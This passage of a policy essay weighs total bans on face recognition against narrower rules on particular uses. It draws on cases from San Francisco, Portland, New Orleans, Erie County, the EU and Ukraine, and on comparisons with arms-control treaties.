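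Supervisor Matt Dorsey has also proposed that people who successfully sue the city under the ordinance should no longer recover their legal fees. He argues that the fees encourage baseless suits over an "absurdly detailed and onerous" law and could enrich the activists who helped write it (The Voice of San Francisco). Although it is reasonable to object to paying for suits about paperwork, the police have admitted breaking the ban, and few residents could afford to sue them without the prospect of recovering their fees. The proposal was still pending in July 2026.

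Judging by the known searches, San Francisco's ban still seems to have some effect on police use of face recognition, so 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026) goes too far in concluding that the ban has become ineffective. However, the city is making future violations harder to discover and challenge.

### Portland, Brussels and western New York

The first lawsuit under Portland's private-sector ban was against Jacksons Food Stores, a convenience store chain. InfoLawGroup's *Portland's Facial-Recognition Ban Sees its First Lawsuit; Baltimore's Ban Expires* explains that the chain's cameras compared customers with a list of people suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct, and kept out those who matched. Jacksons had installed the system in three local stores before the ban, and the plaintiffs said it kept using the system afterwards (C-Store Dive).

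The two plaintiffs said Jacksons had scanned them on 5 January 2021, four days after the ban took effect. According to Stoel Rives' *Class Action Suits Targeting Biometric Information Continue to Seek Large Payouts*, they claimed no specific loss apart from the breach of privacy, but sought $1,000 a day for themselves and every other customer scanned.

Fixed damages make the ban enforceable, because without them hardly anyone would sue over a scan that lost them no money. The total can also become very large. If 500 customers scanned in one day each won $1,000, the store would owe $500,000. That would be a fair way to prevent another case like Rite Aid's, but it is severe for a store that deletes each template at once and looks only for people who have attacked its staff.

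It is too early to say whether the EU's narrow bans work. The Future of Privacy Forum found that a year after Article 5 began to apply, no authority had announced any action under it. The Forum says enforcement could start in August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says August 2026. The Commission reported in May 2026 that countries were still choosing the authorities responsible. Most of the governments it consulted saw no need to change the list of banned practices, mainly because they had too little experience of it.

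Some American lawmakers are moving towards broader bans. In 2026 Erie County, which includes Buffalo, banned businesses from collecting, storing or selling customers' biometric data. Its legislature passed the law 7–3 after the supermarket chain Wegmans confirmed that it used face recognition at some stores, according to WKBW's *Erie County bans businesses from collecting, storing or selling customers' biometric data*. The law also covers fingerprints, voice prints and the way people walk, with some exceptions. In WBEN's *Erie County's biometrics ban may end up in court*, a local security expert, Jeff Rinaldo, complained that legislators might have banned good uses along with bad ones.

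New York City is considering a similar step. Its council held a hearing in May on a proposal to stop businesses from tracking the public with biometric tools (New York City Council's *NYC Council pushes to ban stores from collecting biometric data* (2026)). Mayor Zohran Mamdani has endorsed a bill to ban face recognition in places open to the public, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group.

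No country, state or city seems to have banned all uses of face recognition. Baltimore probably came closest. Its 2021 ordinance applied to private individuals and companies as well as most of the city government, and made violations a crime. But it exempted the city's police, as well as any system that controls access to buildings or devices, and it expired at the end of 2022.

Portland's ban is broad, but its preamble describes it as a safeguard "until better infrastructure and policies are in place".

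### When a total ban would be better

A total ban is better than rules on particular uses only if the extra abuse it prevents outweighs the good uses it stops and any extra cost of enforcing it:

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *B* + *C*

As before, *p* is the probability of grave abuse under rules on particular uses, *q* is the probability under a total ban, *H* is the harm of that abuse, and *B* is the value of the good uses that only the total ban would stop. *C* is the extra cost of enforcing the ban, and is negative if the ban is cheaper to enforce than the rules.

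The table uses invented numbers. Harms, benefits and costs are in the same arbitrary units and cover ten years.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *H* | Extra abuse prevented | *B* + *C* | Better law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on uses are fairly leaky | 6% | 4% | 10,000 | 200 | 150 | Total ban |
| The rules hold a little better | 5% | 4% | 10,000 | 100 | 150 | Rules on uses |
| The abuse would be ten times worse | 5% | 4% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 150 | Total ban |
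| The government ignores either law | 60% | 60% | 100,000 | 0 | 150 | Rules on uses |

Changing the risk by one point reverses the result between the first two rows, and nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. If the possible harm is large enough, even a very small reduction in risk justifies the ban, so someone who fears a police state most will find the third row convincing. But a large *H* is not evidence that *p* and *q* differ, and if they don't, the ban takes away the good uses without reducing the risk.

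A total ban must also be compared with good rules, not with the weak ones that most places have now. Suppose the risk of grave abuse is 20% with no rules, 5% if the law bans live identification and scraped databases, and 4% under a total ban. Compared with having no rules, the total ban cuts the risk by 16 points, but the narrower law cuts it by 15 and still lets people unlock their phones with their faces.

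The two sides base their arguments on different quantities. Hartzog and Selinger think *p* is high, because rules on uses will fail, and *H* is enormous. Stark thinks *B* is small because other methods do most jobs as well. People who say nobody can uninvent the technology are arguing that *q* is nearly as high as *p* and that *C* is large.

A legislature can judge each use separately by asking whether banning it would reduce the risk of grave abuse enough to justify losing its benefits. This test could easily support banning live identification in public but not phone unlocking. A critic who wants to ban both has to show that allowing phone unlocking would make a ban on live identification harder to enforce.

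### Whether the lines between uses hold

Rules on uses may not hold, partly because legislators change them. New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in 2020, then allowed it in 2022 for investigating violent crimes. In May 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that officers had for two years been receiving live alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras, apparently breaking an ordinance that allowed searches only for particular suspects.

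New Orleans is good evidence that a permitted use can grow into a forbidden one, especially when somebody else owns the cameras. But the city council had first banned police use, then repealed the ban when residents became more worried about crime. A total ban can be repealed in the same way. It may even be more vulnerable, because people who want to unlock their phones with their faces would oppose it, as well as police chiefs who want to find suspects.

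Hidden abuse is a better argument for a total ban. An outsider who sees a camera on a lamppost cannot tell whether someone has added a protester to its watchlist. Under a total ban, the outsider only has to find out whether the face recognition software is running. San Francisco's licence plate database shows how hard it can be to police the purpose of a search. According to 48 Hills, an audit in May 2026 found nearly 300 improper searches of the database in a year. Agencies outside California had also run more than 1.6 million searches, although state law forbids sharing the data with them. At least 19 of those searches were related to immigration enforcement.

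Police could misuse a searchable record of everyone's movements without anyone outside the police noticing, which is a strong reason to forbid them to build one. It is a much weaker reason to ban uses that have no such record, such as phone locks, which have no list to which an official could secretly add a name.

Databases can also outlast the governments that build them. The former Afghan government and its foreign backers collected faces, fingerprints and iris scans, partly to pay soldiers and keep insurgents out of the army. In 2022 Human Rights Watch reported that the Taliban controlled the systems these governments had left behind, which could help them find people who had worked for their enemies. Once the Taliban had the data, no rule the old government had made about its use could bind them.

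A legislature should therefore be very reluctant to allow large databases of faces, even for a good purpose and under a government it trusts. Once a database exists, the only reliable protection is to delete it before a hostile government takes power, and officials may not have time. But the ban only needs to cover large databases, because a blind person's camera that held templates of ten friends would have been of no use to the Taliban.

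### Good uses and the people who ignore the law

Portland's ordinance shows how a broad ban can cover uses that lawmakers may not have considered. It defines a "private entity" to include any individual, and its exceptions do not mention disability. Read literally, it prohibits a blind person from using a device like OrCam's to recognise a friend in a café. The friend's consent might not make this legal because, as the law firm Perkins Coie points out, the ordinance has no general exception for consent. Organisers of a conference in a Portland hotel would face the same problem if they let blind guests use face recognition to identify others who had signed up.

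Nobody is likely to sue a blind customer for using face recognition to recognise a friend, but a manufacturer's lawyers might still advise switching the function off in Portland. The council could fix this with a short exception for devices that recognise only people who have agreed to it and immediately delete everyone else's faces.

The EFF opposed Portland's private-sector ban partly because critics use face recognition to expose the technology's faults, as the ACLU did when it tested Amazon's software on members of Congress. A complete ban on private use would make such tests illegal, and even Portland's narrower ban would stop a campaigner from demonstrating the software on a volunteer in a café. Legislators could exempt research too, but each exemption makes the law less of a ban on the technology itself.

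Opponents of a total ban also argue that lawless governments will ignore it. They are right about China, where the state that would enforce the ban is buying the systems. But a ban can be worth passing in Canada even if it would not work in China. The argument is relevant only in a country whose institutions are so weak that its police would ignore a ban, and those police would ignore rules on particular uses too. In that case, as the last row of the table shows, a total ban adds no safety and ordinary people still lose the good uses.

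Democracies can act against abuse abroad without banning the technology at home. The EFF wants companies to investigate government customers before selling them surveillance technology, as exporters already do in some other trades. This could make it harder for governments without domestic suppliers to buy the technology, but it would not stop China, which has its own.

A total ban on face recognition is especially hard to enforce against individuals because the software is widely available. A stalker can run it on a laptop at home, and no inspector will know. A police force that wants to watch a whole city is easier to detect, because it needs hundreds of cameras, a large store of photographs and a contractor. The cameras are visible on lampposts, and the spending appears in budgets. A ban therefore works best against the large systems that critics fear most, but that is not a reason to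 extend it to every phone.

### How the world bans chemical weapons

Arms control is a better comparison than Stark's plutonium, because states have had to ban weapons made from substances that people also need. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. It allows toxic chemicals intended for permitted purposes, such as medicine, farming or industry, if the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", and treats all other toxic chemicals as weapons.

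The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of chlorine as a weapon but not the chemical itself. Water companies use chlorine to kill bacteria, so a total ban would endanger public health. A soldier who fills a bomb with it has made a chemical weapon, even though chlorine is not on the Convention's lists of specially controlled chemicals. The Convention limits each country to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals on those lists, such as nerve agents, and allows them only for research, medicine and protection.

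A law on face recognition could copy both parts of this rule by forbidding anyone to identify people without a permitted purpose and by treating the size of a system as evidence of its purpose. A shop that says it wants to protect staff from a few violent offenders does not need 30,000 face templates, just as a laboratory that says it is testing gas masks does not need several tonnes of sarin. Inspectors could then act on the size of a database without proving what its owner meant to do with it.

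The comparison has limits, because face recognition software and databases are much easier to copy and hide than a stock of chemicals. The Convention also has not stopped every violation. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had dropped chlorine on civilians. But the member states did not respond by banning chlorine, since that would have deprived other countries of clean water without disarming Syria.

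Critics of face recognition could cite the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines instead. It bans the mines almost completely. An earlier agreement had tried to regulate how armies used mines, and many governments judged it too weak. This is the best precedent for the argument that rules on uses fail. However, landmines have no civilian uses, so the treaty's supporters could admit that mines were useful to armies without having to give up anything like a phone lock or a device for blind people. Even this ban has proved reversible, as Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

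### Identifying the war dead

War is one of the hardest cases for a ban on particular uses, because the most useful database may also be the hardest to justify. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Clearview gave Ukrainian officials free access to its search engine, which included pictures from Russian social media. *The Washington Post* reported that within 50 days the officials had run more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russian soldiers. Ukrainian volunteers told the families of 582 dead soldiers what had happened, and sent some families photographs of the bodies.

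Identifying the dead is a good purpose. The Geneva Conventions require armies to try to identify enemy dead and pass on the information. Without identification, families may wait years to learn whether a son is alive. A dead soldier no longer needs obscurity, though his relatives may want to keep his death private.

Fingerprints, dental records and DNA are more reliable than face recognition, but investigators need something to compare them with, and an enemy government may refuse to help. Injury and decay can change a face so much that the software finds the wrong person, and someone could then tell a mother that her living son is dead. Officials should treat a face match as a lead and look for confirmation, such as a tattoo, an identity disc or DNA from a relative.

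Ukraine had a humanitarian purpose, but its officials also hoped that news of the deaths would turn Russians against the war. A photograph of a corpse sent without warning is a cruel way to give a family that news. A rule could let an army use face recognition to identify a body but forbid it to send pictures to relatives. The army would instead have to pass the name to the Red Cross, which already traces missing people in wartime.

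The database is harder to deal with. Clearview could help identify Russian soldiers only because it had copied millions of Russians' pictures without asking. A total ban would prevent this copying, but so would a narrower ban on scraping, unless it had an exception for war. An exception would let a company permanently keep pictures of everybody's face in case of a future war, which would give police and intelligence agencies the same power to identify people in peacetime.

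It would be better for the Red Cross to hold photographs sent in by families looking for missing relatives, and compare only those with pictures of the dead. This would help every family that came forward without enrolling anyone else. It would miss soldiers whose families did not know about it or were afraid to take part, so some bodies that Clearview could have identified would remain unnamed. A legislature that bans scraped databases should admit that this is a real loss. The loss is still probably worth accepting, because Clearview's database would expose hundreds of millions of living people to searches for as long as it existed.

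A total ban on face recognition would stop Clearview, but it would also stop the Red Cross's humanitarian use, even where that use doesn't require a database of the general public.

### Positions between the two extremes

The EFF would ban all government use of face recognition, including buying searches from private companies, but allow private use if people consent. Companies would need written permission before computing someone's template. They could not sell it, and would have to delete it once it had served its purpose. They could not punish anyone who refused, for example by charging a higher price or making them wait in a longer line. People could sue companies that violated their rights, as they already can under a 2008 Illinois law.

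These rules would work well against advertising screens and strangers' glasses. They would also stop a shop from keeping a short watchlist of people who have attacked its staff, since the attackers would never give written consent. If a court applied the rules literally, a blind person could not use a camera that computes a template, even for a second, of anyone nearby who had not agreed in writing. The EFF's position is therefore stricter than its defence of private use suggests, and it would need an exception for momentary comparisons.

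Its ban on government use is simpler but gives up the most benefits. Police could not use face recognition to look for a kidnapped child or a murderer, and public agencies could not use it to help identify disaster victims. The EFF argues that the technology is "simply too threatening" in the government's hands. That is a good argument against live cameras and databases of the whole population, but it is less convincing against a search of existing mugshots with a judge's approval, if police must also find independent evidence before an arrest.

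In *Ban Facial Recognition Technologies for Children—and for Everyone Else* (2020), the lawyer Lindsey Barrett goes further than the EFF and calls for a ban on commercial use too. The article begins with children, who have less choice than adults about where they go and whose faces the software recognises less accurately. But a ban that protected only children would be very hard to apply, because the same cameras scan children and adults in shops and churches and at concerts. Barrett therefore concludes that the law should protect everybody.

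Barrett also rejects the approach that the EFF admires in Illinois. Barrett argues that laws based on notice and consent are a poor defence against cameras that people may not notice, particularly since nobody can change their face after a leak. This argument is right about cameras in public places, where store signs have not obtained real consent, but it is much less persuasive when people set up a device for themselves. Barrett's main reasons for a comprehensive ban are that people cannot escape the technology and that it threatens basic freedoms, and neither applies to a phone lock that its owner can switch off.

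Daniel Therrien, then Canada's privacy commissioner, took almost the opposite approach in evidence to a parliamentary committee in May 2019. He favoured prohibiting or suspending particular uses over banning the technology itself, because some uses, including some by the police, might benefit the public enough to justify the loss of privacy (openparliament.ca (2019)). The AI Act follows the same principle.

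Therrien's approach keeps the largest number of good uses legal, but it depends on legislators spotting dangerous ones before they spread. A list of banned uses written in 2019 might have left out smart glasses. A legislature could reduce this risk by banning identification without consent unless a law allows it. Supporters of a new use would then have to make a case for it before it became legal, while verifying a willing user's identity would remain legal.

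People disagree less about live surveillance than about a total ban. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst whose article Barrett cites, dismissed the alarm of 2019 as a "technopanic", but even he wanted to prohibit governments from tracking people in real time with face recognition. He would still let them use it to investigate crimes afterwards.

A moratorium is a ban that lasts until a set date or until a condition is met. It is attractive when a technology is spreading faster than legislators can study it, because it is easier to refuse cameras than to remove them once they are installed. It also makes the people who want to use the technology show that it is safe. The UK government's plan for a new law would be stronger if London's police had to wait for that law before installing permanent cameras.

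Barrett describes proposals for strict privacy rules and a moratorium on face recognition until developers have corrected its biases. If accuracy were the only test, much better software could end the moratorium even though people would still lose their obscurity. It would be more useful to keep the moratorium until independent trials have shown a benefit and courts and inspectors have the power to enforce limits on whom the police may look for.

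A moratorium that ends on a fixed date may expire before the legislature has passed permanent rules. California banned face recognition on police body cameras for three years from 2020, and the ban lapsed at the start of 2023 without a permanent law to replace it. A legislature that wants time to write better rules should keep the moratorium in force until it has voted on them.
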